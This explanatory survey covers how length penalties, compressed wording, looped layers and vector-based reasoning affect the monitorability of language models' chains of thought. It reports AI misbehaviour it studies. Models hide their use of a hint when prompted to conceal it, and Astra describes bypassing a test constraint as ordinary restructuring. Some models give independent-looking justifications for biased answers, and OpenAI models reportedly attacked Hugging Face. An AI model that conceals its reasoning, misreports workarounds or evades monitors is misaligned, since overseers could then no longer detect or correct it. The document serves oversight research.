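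In a second method, the developer samples, say, eight solutions to each problem, discards the wrong ones, and trains the model on the shortest of the rest. This favours solutions without false starts, but it also favours lucky guesses. If one of eight attempts at a four-option question skips the reasoning and guesses, it has a 25% chance of being right, and if it is right, it will probably be the shortest. A quarter of such questions would then teach the model to guess. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping only questions that the model nearly always gets right, or by having another model check the working.

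Long-to-short transfer moves the skill of a model that reasons at length into one that writes briefly. Averaging the two models' weights is the method that takes the least compute, and Kalwar and colleagues' partial masking is another. On graph colouring, their student models wrote less than the teacher and scored higher, so at least on that task the omitted text did more harm than good.

With terse drafting, the prompt or the training examples show each step in only a few words. Frontier models have partly adopted this style. In samples that OpenAI published, GPT-5.5 drops articles and subjects and writes things like "Need solve." A reader loses nothing from that. GPT-5.6 Sol went further on a physics question, in a test whose instructions made ordinary sentences awkward to write. The question was about unstable particles, which travel farther before they decay the faster they move. A third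 of them reach a detector when their Lorentz factor, a measure of speed, is about 20, and the model had to find the factor at which two thirds would. After some remarks about the instructions, its whole calculation was one line:

20 × ln(3) ÷ ln(3 ÷ 2) ≈ 54.2

This is correct, and a physicist can reconstruct the derivation. The share of particles that arrive is e^(−k/γ), where γ is the Lorentz factor and k depends on the distance. The first case gives k = 20 × ln(3), and the second gives γ = k ÷ ln(3 ÷ 2). The model wrote none of these steps. It either remembered the formula or set up and combined the two equations inside the network, so even this short line leaves out steps as well as words.

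### An experiment with a length penalty

Bakker and Anwar measured what a length penalty does to an open model, GPT-OSS-120B. They adapted a rule from earlier research that applies the penalty only when the model gets every attempt at a question right. For such a question:

reward = 1 − (length − median length) ÷ (maximum length − median length)

Correct attempts no longer than the median get the full reward of 1. If eight correct attempts have a median length of 700 tokens and a maximum of 1,200, an attempt of 900 tokens gets 0.6. The longest gets 0, the same as a wrong answer. Because the median falls as the model writes less, the pressure to shorten continues until the model starts to make mistakes on that question.

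The rule should protect accuracy because it never penalizes length on questions the model sometimes gets wrong. The researchers trained the model on GPQA, the set of science questions that GPQA Diamond comes from. They tested it on GPQA Diamond, on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, and on 60 problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition.

| | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
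|---|---|---|---|
| Median reasoning tokens on GPQA | 681 | 315 | 230 |
| Accuracy, GPQA Diamond | 50.4% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | 78.6% | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy, AIME | 77.9% | 60.8% | 58.8% |
| Monitorability, GPQA Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Monitorability, MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Monitorability, AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |

GPT-5.6 Luna rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer) and legibility (whether a person can understand it without help). The monitorability score is √(coverage × legibility).

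Accuracy on AIME fell by 19 points, although the model had trained only on science questions and the rule penalized length only on the ones that were easy for it. The model seems to have learned a general habit of stopping early, even on mathematics problems that needed the written reasoning. The argument that a length penalty leaves valuable reasoning alone holds for the training problems, but the brevity learned there can spread to problems where it does harm. Monitorability fell less than one might expect for a text that had lost two thirds of its length, and the judge still rated most of the reasoning complete and readable.

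### Repetition, wording and missing steps

A chain of thought can get shorter for several reasons, and the 12 × 34 example shows how to test for three of them.

| Change | Before → after | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Less repetition | 48, 360, "12 × 4 is 48, yes", 408 → 48, 360, 408 | Delete the passage from the old text and let the model continue. The answers stay the same. |
| Fewer words | "First I multiply 12 by 4, which gives 48" → 48 | Ask a reader to write out the full argument. Every step is still there. |
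| A step inside the network | 48, 360, 408 → 360, 408 | Ask the old and new models to answer with no text. The new one does better. |

The test for repetition needs many questions, because a check that catches an error 4% of the time looks like repetition the other 96%. The test for internal steps needs a comparison with the old model, which may have written the step out without needing to. In that case, its score without any text would have been high before the training too. If accuracy falls when the text gets shorter, the model has dropped some of the reasoning without replacing it.

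By that standard, the model in the length-penalty experiment lost some reasoning altogether, at least on AIME. Bakker and Anwar also ran a version of the deletion test. They cut each chain of thought off at successive points and let the model continue from each point many times. They call a passage consequential if it changed the probability of the final answer by more than a set threshold. After the penalty, chains of thought on GPQA Diamond averaged 24 sentences, down from 71, and 26% of the passages were consequential, down from 29%.

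The share of consequential passages stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty removed influential and idle passages in similar proportions. If training had cut only idle text, the share would have roughly tripled. However, a shorter text may combine several influential steps in one passage. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the missing reasoning moved into the network, which would require comparing direct answers before and after training. That comparison matters more for frontier models, because the better pretraining that Pachocki and colleagues studied can enable a model to skip steps, and a length penalty then rewards skipping them.

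### Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor

The most systematic study of length and monitoring is *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues, which the company summarizes in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). It treats monitoring as prediction. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, tries to predict something about its behaviour. The researchers built 13 evaluations with 24 environments in all, of three types:

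- In an intervention test, they change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.
- In an outcome test, they can check some property of the result independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

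The score, called g-mean², is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, so a monitor scores well only if it can tell cheating from honest work. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because its true negative rate is zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

OpenAI found that monitors did much better in almost every setting when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final outputs, and that monitorability scores rose as models reasoned for longer. The researchers varied the length by changing the effort setting of the same model on the same tasks, so the rise does not merely reflect differences between tasks. Longer reasoning does not guarantee monitorability, which was very low on a test of whether a monitor can detect that a model is adjusting its moral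 judgement to please the user.

In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then hardly changed. But the same summary lists limits on thinking time or tokens as one way such training could still harm monitorability, because they encourage shorter reasoning.

### A small model that thinks long or a large one that thinks briefly

Guan and colleagues trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, and gave them all the same reinforcement learning in mathematics, science and coding. They ran each model at many effort settings and compared models at settings where their scores were similar. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match the capability of a large one at low effort, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI suggests that a larger network does more computing per token, which gives it more opportunity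 to reason in its activations instead of in text.

The more readable choice takes more computing, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Suppose the large model writes 2,000 tokens per question, and a model with a quarter of the weights needs 12,000 tokens to reach the same accuracy. The small model does a quarter of the arithmetic per token but writes six times as many tokens, so it uses 1.5 times as much computing. If the large model's reasoning costs $0.02 per question, the small model's costs about $0.03, which adds about $10,000 a day for a service that answers a million questions a day.

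The extra waiting costs much more than the extra computing. By Erdil's rule of thumb, a model with a quarter of the weights is twice as fast per token. The large model finishes in 20 seconds at 100 tokens a second, and the small one takes 60 seconds at 200 tokens a second. For a user whose time is worth $30 an hour, the extra 40 seconds cost $0.33, while the extra computing costs $0.01. So the small model makes most sense for work that nobody is waiting for. Guan and colleagues leave waiting time out of their comparison.

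A developer could also use the additional computing to make the large model think longer, which would raise both its capability and its monitorability. When OpenAI compared the two options using the same amount of computing, the small model was a little less capable but much easier to monitor. The evidence is limited, because the researchers trained each model only once and the middle-sized one did not fit the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, and a smaller model may fall further behind on unfamiliar work.

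Asking a model questions after it answers may be a way to get more text with less compute. In preliminary tests, the researchers kept a model's reasoning and answer in its context and asked whether it had, for instance, used the hint or done anything "sketchy". This improved monitoring, most of all when the original reasoning was short. It helped less if the monitor saw only the reply to the follow-up question, because the models revealed more in the reasoning they wrote before replying. If a follow-up question and its answer total 1,000 tokens, using them on 2% of requests adds an average of 20 tokens per request. But the model gives this account after its original answer, so that answer did not depend on it.

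### Astra's compressed reasoning

UK AISI examined the raw reasoning of Astra, a frontier model, before release, and OpenAI published the results in the system card. The institute found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally understand the reasoning, although unclear phrases are more frequent. UK AISI expects that some of these phrases, but not all, would make sense to a reader who knew the context.

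UK AISI read only reasoning from single-turn exchanges. It has preliminary evidence that reasoning may become less legible in the later turns of longer tasks, where oversight of agents matters most. After 50 turns, an agent may have given its own names to files, plans and earlier results, and a monitor that sees one passage would lack the context to interpret them. Giving the monitor the whole history would help with that kind of shorthand, but it would have to process much more input.

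Compressed wording seems to be a smaller problem than missing text. OpenAI tested Astra on Guan and colleagues' evaluations, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Astra's chains of thought were harder to monitor than Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the overall difference to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly empty. In three of the environments, including one that tests whether a model will cheat on an impossible coding task, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer chains of thought of similar length.

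Astra remained worse in two environments even when it wrote at length. In one, a patient's opinion in a health question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that looked independent of that opinion. Bürger and colleagues found a similar effect with the patient's sex, and it isn't clear that writing more solves the problem. On short attempts at the impossible coding tasks, Astra's reasoning also tended to describe its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol's was more open about bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not regard this as proof that Astra was hiding anything, but Astra's description was misleading even though it was fully readable.

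Astra's actions and final outputs, however, were easier to monitor than Sol's. In two environments this was a real improvement, because Astra's answers more often acknowledged the hint or opinion that had influenced them, but in others it reflected quirks of the tests. A monitor given the reasoning, actions and final outputs still generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, so the clearer outputs did not make up for the lost reasoning.

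### Training to make reasoning more informative

Bakker and Anwar also tried to repair the model they had compressed. Their method rewards a chain of thought for making the model's own output more predictable. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The reward for chain i is:

reward = [log p(answer i | question, chain i) − log (average of p(answer i | question, chain k) over all chains k)] ÷ length of answer i

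Suppose there are four chains, and answer i has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.9 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.1. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after all four chains, the reward is log(1) = 0, because reading the chain adds nothing to what one could predict from the question. The average of this log ratio over many attempts estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

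The researchers focus training on the less informative chains of thought, so that a few excellent ones cannot account for the gain. They also limit how much the model can change the answers it gives after a particular chain of thought. Without this limit, it could raise its reward by giving words private meanings, which would make the text more informative to the model but less informative to everyone else.

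Starting from the model after 200 steps of compression, the better of two settings gave these results:

| Test set | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The median length on GPQA rose from 230 tokens to 311, still less than half of the original 681. Accuracy on AIME rose from 58.8% to 64.2%, well short of the original 77.9%. For compression, most of the lost monitorability was recovered only on GPQA Diamond, and only just, although the paper's abstract reports recovering most or all of it across three kinds of degraded model. The recovery was smallest on mathematics, where compression had also reduced accuracy the most.

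Even these percentages are somewhat uncertain. In the same paper's comparison of two versions of the method, the repaired model scores 3.465 on GPQA Diamond, slightly below the compressed model's score of 3.480 before repair in the main results. The two sets of scores presumably come from different rounds of judging, and the original gap was only about 0.3 points on a four-point scale.

Other results suggest the method can do more than repair damage. The researchers applied it to a small R1-distilled Qwen model and had a monitor read partial chains of thought and predict whether the final response would be safe. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. The share of the model's responses that were unsafe also fell from 25.7% to 19.0%, although nobody had told it which responses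 were unsafe. The method also helped with models that had learned in earlier training to obscure their reasoning.

The gains usually came with longer reasoning. Training the uncompressed GPT-OSS-120B in this way lengthened its average chain of thought on GPQA Diamond from 71 sentences to 115. On a set of ethical questions, a smaller model's reasoning nearly doubled in length. The extra text would raise a developer's costs, offsetting part of the saving if the developer had already shortened the reasoning to save money.

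The reward also doesn't encourage the model to write down a consideration that influences every attempt at a question in the same way, because the chains of thought then don't differ in what they predict. A persistent bias could be such a consideration. The method is better suited to cases where the model cheats on only some attempts, because the text can then show whether it is about to cheat.

The repair also did not undo another effect of compression. After adjusting for length, the researchers found that the compressed model followed instructions about the form of its own reasoning 6.1% of the time, up from 3.2% before compression. The rate was still between 6% and 7% after the repair. Such control makes reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. The researchers had degraded all these models on purpose or trained them on narrow sets of questions. Bakker and Anwar leave open whether the method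 works on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents, whether its effects survive further training, and whether reasoning can stay both short and informative.

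## Looped layers and reasoning in vectors instead of words

Length penalties and internalization don't change the network's design, so a model with 60 layers has only those 60 layers to do the reasoning it no longer writes down. Other designs raise that limit. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, passes vectors instead of words from one reasoning step to the next. Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth models, run some of their layers several times before producing each word.

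### Feeding vectors back in place of words

A Coconut model chooses no tokens while it is reasoning. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, describe the procedure that models of this kind follow:

1. The model reads the question as usual, followed by a marker that opens the reasoning.
2. It runs a forward pass, takes the last layer's activations at the current position, and uses them as the input to the next pass. It repeats this a fixed number of times. Some versions transform the vector before feeding it back.
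3. After a marker that closes the reasoning, the model goes back to choosing tokens and writes its answer.

For 12 × 34, the model might produce one vector that represents 48, another that represents 360, and then write 408. But a single vector could also hold both partial products, or several half-finished approaches to a harder problem. If the last layer has 4,096 activations of 16 bits each, the vector takes up 65,536 bits, while a token carries about 17.

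Each vector takes one forward pass to produce, just as a token does. Reasoning in vectors therefore reduces computation only if the model needs fewer vectors than tokens.

It also has to learn what to put in them, and nobody has examples of good vectors to show it. Two later methods, CODI and SIM-CoT, solve this by distillation. In CODI, one network plays both teacher and student. As the teacher it writes out the steps, and as the student it uses vectors. Training improves the answers of both and pulls the student's activations just before the answer towards the teacher's. SIM-CoT adds a second network that has to reconstruct each written step from the matching vector. Ferreira and colleagues compared the results on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model:

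| Correct answers | No reasoning | CODI | SIM-CoT | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 25.5% | 55.5% | 56.1% | 61.9% |
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 68.3% | 66.4% | 64.4% | 62.9% |

On the mathematics problems, reasoning in vectors raised the score by more than four fifths as much as written steps did. But the problems were short, and the written steps were bare equations such as 3 × 400 = 1200. On the common-sense questions, every kind of reasoning lowered the score, so written steps produced no gain for the vectors to match.

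### Running the same layers several times

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model with eight layers in three groups. Two layers (P) convert the text x into vectors e. A block of four layers (R) then runs r times, and two final layers (C) turn the result into probabilities p for the next token:

e = P(x)

s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)), for i from 1 to r

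p = C(s_r)

The starting state s_0 is random noise. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, but the model stores weights for only eight.

Each loop gets the original input e as well as the latest state. An old method for finding square roots shows why this is useful. It finds the square root of 34 by starting with a guess g and repeatedly replacing it with the average of g and 34 ÷ g. A guess of 6 becomes 5.833 and then 5.831, which is correct to three decimal places. The same step improves the guess each time, but it needs the 34 in every round. The starting guess hardly matters, so it can be random.

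Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, averaging about 32, so whoever runs the finished model can choose how many to use. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, notes that the benefit of extra loops depended on the task. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, levelled off after about eight loops, while mathematics and programming scores improved with more.

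A looped model still produces a token after its last loop and can write a chain of thought like any other model, but it can do more computation between tokens. Later models have mostly used few loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, and ByteDance's Ouro 2.6B runs 48 layers four times. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass improved the model a little, but not enough to justify the extra computation.

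### What a loop saves and what it costs

The surest benefit of looping layers is that the weights take less memory. A model that runs 22 layers twice stores about half as many layer weights as one with 44 different layers. But Raschka points out that it needs as much arithmetic as the 44-layer model, and just as large a key-value cache, because the activations on the second pass differ from those on the first. Nanbeige's developers tried using one cache for both passes, which halved the cache but made the model worse.

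Looping can also save computing if the model then writes less, but it makes every token more expensive, including the tokens of the question. Take the earlier request with 1,000 tokens of input, 8,000 of reasoning and 300 of answer, and suppose a developer makes the model loop through all its layers. Counting arithmetic alone, the looped model breaks even at these lengths:

| Loops | Reasoning tokens at which the arithmetic breaks even |
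|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 3,350 |
| 4 | 1,025 |
| 8 | impossible, even with no reasoning |

With eight loops, just reading the question and writing the answer takes more arithmetic than the whole request did before.

There is little evidence that looping shortens reasoning that much. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran the reasoning versions of Ouro with the default four loops and with eight. Under one set of prompts, the average length fell from 3,489 tokens to 3,459 for the 2.6-billion-weight model and rose from 3,745 to 4,177 for a 1.4-billion-weight version. However, they only raised the loop count on models that were already trained. A developer who trained a looped model with a length penalty might well teach it to reason in the loops instead of in text.

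The full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, combines the two ideas in this section by feeding each token back together with the last layer's activations. According to Raschka, a base model with this design and a billion weights wrote shorter solutions to competition problems without losing accuracy, but the effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

Looping also has to compete with the other ways to spend a training budget. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured this with 116 training runs. Every model passed each token through 20 layers. Some had 20 different layers, while the looped ones had two at each end and a shared block in the middle: eight layers run twice, four run four times, or two run eight times. All of them did nearly the same arithmetic per token, but the looped ones had as little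 as 31% of the weights. The researchers then fitted this formula to the results:

loss = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_loop)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

N_once is the number of weights outside the loop, N_loop the number inside it, and D the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α, β and φ are constants estimated from the training runs. φ measures how much repeating a block helps. If it were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if it were 0, the extra runs would add nothing. The estimate was 0.46, which makes four runs worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9 blocks, and eight runs worth about 2.6.

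A model with 410 million weights, roughly half of them in a block that runs four times, takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with about a billion weights (205 + 4 × 205 million). But it performs only as well as an ordinary model with just under 600 million (205 + 1.9 × 205 million). The paper's own figure is 580 million.

This comparison tests how well models predict ordinary text, which depends heavily on stored knowledge. Schwethelm and colleagues mention earlier comparisons using equal compute, in which looped models did worse on knowledge but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning. That makes sense, because repeating a layer adds steps but no capacity to store more facts. Looping may therefore help most with reasoning, which people now monitor through text.

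*SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka summarizes, describes a way to avoid much of the penalty. The researchers made the layers of their looped models narrower and used the freed weights to add experts, which are sub-networks of which only a few run for any given token. The total number of weights therefore stayed the same as in the ordinary models. The looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss. That gain is worthwhile but much smaller than the 50% to 90% reduction in computing power that Kahn cites from other studies.

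### Why text is easier to train

Training adjusts the weights using backpropagation, which traces the error backwards through every operation that led to it. With 32 loops of four layers, this means going back through 128 layers and keeping the activations from all of them in memory. The training signal can also fade or explode on the way. Over 32 loops, it shrinks to 3% of its original size if each loop multiplies it by 0.9, and grows 21-fold if each loop multiplies it by 1.1.

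Geiping and colleagues traced the error back through only the last eight loops, so memory use no longer grew with the loop count. Schwethelm and colleagues found that this kind of shortcut lowered φ from 0.46 to 0.38, which means each loop contributed less. The overall loss still improved, presumably because each training step took less compute and left room for more training data. Carrying several parallel streams of activations between loops raised φ to 0.65. At that value, a block run four times is worth about 2.5 blocks, so better designs could make looping considerably more attractive.

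Coconut-style models are also harder to train in parallel. When an ordinary transformer trains on a page of 4,000 tokens, it can predict all of them at once, because the input to every pass is already on the page. If each pass also needed a vector from the pass before, the computer would have to run 4,000 passes one after another. Looped transformers avoid this because they can repeat a layer for all the tokens at once. This may be why looping has been used in larger models. The largest model for which Ferreira and colleagues could get both CODI and SIM-CoT versions had a billion weights, whereas the looped models in *SMELT* had up to 54 billion, not counting the weights that convert tokens to and from vectors.

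Developers also have an enormous supply of worked examples in text, because people have written down their reasoning for centuries. When a written solution goes wrong, a developer can find the bad line, correct it and let the model continue. Another model or a person can also take over a written solution halfway. Drawing tokens at random gives reinforcement learning varied attempts to compare, while a vector fed straight back into the model is the same every time unless the developer adds noise.

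Geiping and colleagues take the opposite view on one of these points, because their model learned to use its loops from ordinary text and needed no special collection of long written solutions. They also hope that vectors can capture kinds of thinking that are hard to put into words, such as judging how objects fit together in space. If so, vectors would suit some tasks better regardless of cost. But an advantage on spatial problems alone would not give developers a reason to drop text for programming or mathematics, where it already works well.

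### Measuring how much a model can do between readable words

Counting layers is a crude way to compare these designs, because a layer can be simple or complicated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore break a network down into elementary operations with at most two inputs, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of such operations that does not pass through anything readable. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding four numbers, for example, has a depth of 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums added together.

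Formally, a calculation's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that performs it. Without the size limit, a giant table of answers to every possible question would count as shallow. Nobody can search all possible circuits, so in practice researchers calculate the depth of the network as built, which gives an upper bound.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

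- In the lower hidden layer, each neuron has one input. It multiplies and then checks for a negative number, which takes 2 steps.
- In the upper hidden layer, each neuron has four inputs. It multiplies (1), adds four products (2) and checks the total (1), which takes 4 steps.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four products (2), which takes 3 steps.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The upper hidden layer takes in four numbers and puts out four, so it can also run in a loop. Each extra run adds 4 steps:

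| Version of the toy network | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| No loops | 9 |
| Upper hidden layer runs 4 times | 2 + 4 × 4 + 3 = 21 |
| Upper hidden layer runs 8 times | 2 + 8 × 4 + 3 = 37 |
| Whole network runs 10 times, passing on an unreadable number | 10 × 9 = 90 |
| Whole network runs 10 times, writing a readable token each time | 9 |

The last two versions do the same amount of sequential computation and differ only in whether a person can read what passes from one run to the next.

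The numbers are much larger for real models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on depth of 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models (1 billion weights) and 11,662 for the largest (27 billion). The largest model has 27 times as many weights, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. A model that could store activations in a lasting memory and build on them from one query to the next would have no fixed limit.

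The result depends heavily on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to whoever makes the calculation. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replace that judgement with rules about how developers built the model. Its output counts as readable if it consists of tokens whose meanings the model first learned from human text, code or images. Developers must not have added vectors or invented tokens to that vocabulary, or retrained the model to use ordinary tokens as a code for something else, such as its own activations. Their estimate for a standard transformer is:

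depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

The two logarithms are rounded up, and width is the number of activations per token in a layer. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Looping all its layers twice gives 10,320. Feeding back 100 vectors gives 516,000. (The group's elementary operations are more powerful than Brown-Cohen and colleagues', so figures from the two methods are not comparable.)

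Redwood Research found no open text-reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any company's private model had more than twice that. The 60-layer model stays within the normal range with two loops, but reasoning in 100 vectors takes it far outside. Even so, the depth of open models has barely grown in recent years, so even doubling it through loops would equal years of ordinary growth.

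A developer can calculate the measure before training because it depends only on the model's design. But it is an upper limit, and a model may use more or less of what the limit allows. Stepwise internalization does not change the measure, even though a model that has learned to multiply without writing out the steps clearly does more unwritten reasoning than it did before.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

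On September 1, 2026, about two days before OpenAI released Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people can't read.) Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was right, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

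Kahn found that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying its technique and taking it much further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said investigators could lose a source of evidence. When OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own in July, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

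Pachocki replied that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that do not depend on changes in architecture.

This reply fits a looped model and an ordinary one equally well. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could have 200 different layers, 100 that run twice, or 50 that run four times. Kahn treats the looping as established and reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited it to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka thought looping highly likely but called it a rumour without official confirmation. On December 5, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" looped. The claim that Astra is looped therefore rests on press reports,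 although OpenAI's chief scientist has publicly stated a limit on its depth.

Raschka also doubts that looping would matter much for monitoring. A looped model is much like a model with more layers, some of which share weights, and nobody raised an alarm when developers added layers. Raschka attributes Astra's shorter reasoning mainly to its being a better model, which makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, writes 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, yet few people consider Sol opaque.

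The comparison with added layers seems right for a model with two or three loops, but it breaks down as the number of loops grows. Adding layers means building and training a bigger model, while someone running a model like Geiping and colleagues' can go from 8 loops to 64 by changing a setting. The comparison between Luna and Sol is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Guan and colleagues found that a large model that thinks briefly is harder to monitor than a small one that thinks at length.

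Others replied to Pachocki that depth may be a poor proxy for what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra can work out far more without writing than earlier OpenAI models could, and its depth, at most twice GPT-4's, does not obviously explain the difference. Better training can make each layer do more useful work without changing the depth.

A limit on depth per token may also not limit the depth of a whole response. Suppose a looped model saves memory by letting its loops share one cache. The early loops for a new token can then read what the late loops stored for the previous token. Their results also go into the cache, so the chain of computation continues from token to token without passing through the words. Geiping and colleagues list cache sharing among the features their design supports. No public evidence shows that Astra does this, but OpenAI could settle the question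 by stating whether its figure covers one token or a full response.

Redwood Research says it is unclear why Astra is less monitorable, but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant part of the cause. In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as better pretraining does. Architecture may therefore have contributed to the decline in monitorability, even if it was not the main cause.

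### Whether looped and latent models are harder to monitor

Wang and colleagues tested this directly by changing the number of loops in the Ouro models. They gave each model questions with a helpful cue, such as a user's guess that happened to be right, and had another model, the monitor, judge whether the chain of thought showed that the cue had been used. To allow for how much the cue mattered, they divided the monitor's detection rate by a lower bound on the share of correct answers that depended on the cue, the same kind of bound Bürger and colleagues used in their study of thyroid diagnoses. If at least half of the correct answers depend on the cue, a monitor that notices it in 30% of them scores 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%.

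On three of eight tasks, more loops made the reasoning harder to monitor, but only when the prompt told the model not to reveal the cue. The smaller model's scores under one such prompt were:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, the scores stayed roughly level. The declines were not linked to shorter reasoning or to changes in accuracy. With more loops, the models more often presented the user's guess as a check on their own work, or did not mention the guess at all. Under the two prompts that asked for concealment, going from four loops to eight raised the larger model's average accuracy by less than a percentage point. The smaller model's rose by about half a point under one prompt and three points under the other. The extra loops may therefore have added little real reasoning,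 and a model trained to exploit them could behave differently.

Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Without any instruction to conceal the cue, it scored 81.35% on average, while the ordinary models scored between 67% and 77%. These models differ in much more than looping, so the result cannot show that looping is harmless, but it does suggest that two loops matter less than the other differences between models. Wang and colleagues also cite a September post by Kuhn, Westover and a co-author, whose title reports that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in the setting they tested.

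When a model reasons in vectors, a text monitor has only the answer to read. Ferreira and colleagues trained models to rely on hints to different degrees, then tested whether three kinds of monitor could detect when a hint had changed the answer. The first read the text, the second read a rough translation of the vectors into words, and the third was a probe on the activations at the answer.

The probe did best for most tasks and models, whether the model reasoned in text, in vectors or not at all. The value of written reasoning depended on the subject. In mathematics, the answer contradicted the last written calculation 79% of the time when a hint had changed the answer and 4% of the time otherwise, so a reader could see that something was wrong. On common-sense questions, the model could write a plausible argument for whatever the hint suggested, and the text gave a monitor no advantage.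 Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than the form of the reasoning.

The probes were less reliable on unfamiliar common-sense questions. Ferreira and colleagues measured how often a probe ranks a random case of hint use above a random case without it, where 50% is chance. The figure was 76% for the model with written reasoning and 74% for CODI, but only 53% for SIM-CoT. On these questions, SIM-CoT's decoder produced the same few words about "people" for every vector, even though the model's training had tied each vector to a written step.

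Probes can also appear to work without detecting anything about the reasoning. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a tiny looped model on a task where the input sometimes leaked information about the reward, and fitted a probe at every loop. All of these probes were perfect, but so were probes on the model before this training and probes on the input alone. They had detected the leak in the input, which a monitor could have seen without looking inside the model. Ferreira and colleagues guarded against this by counting only cases in which the hint changed the answer.

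Google DeepMind has already released DiffusionGemma, a model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds, passing vectors along with the text from each round to the next. Google DeepMind's researchers argue that they can often work out what those vectors encode. Redwood Research thinks interpreting vectors this way is worthwhile but expects it to become less effective as models grow, and doubts that it can fully replace a readable chain of thought.

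Relying on a hint is also much simpler than carrying out a plan. It affects a single answer, and researchers can produce thousands of labelled examples to train a probe, but they have no comparable collection of real cases of scheming. Probes also require access to the activations, which a developer has but its customers and most outside investigators do not. A developer can hand over a written chain of thought, as OpenAI did when UK AISI examined Astra's raw reasoning.

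## How much models can work out without writing

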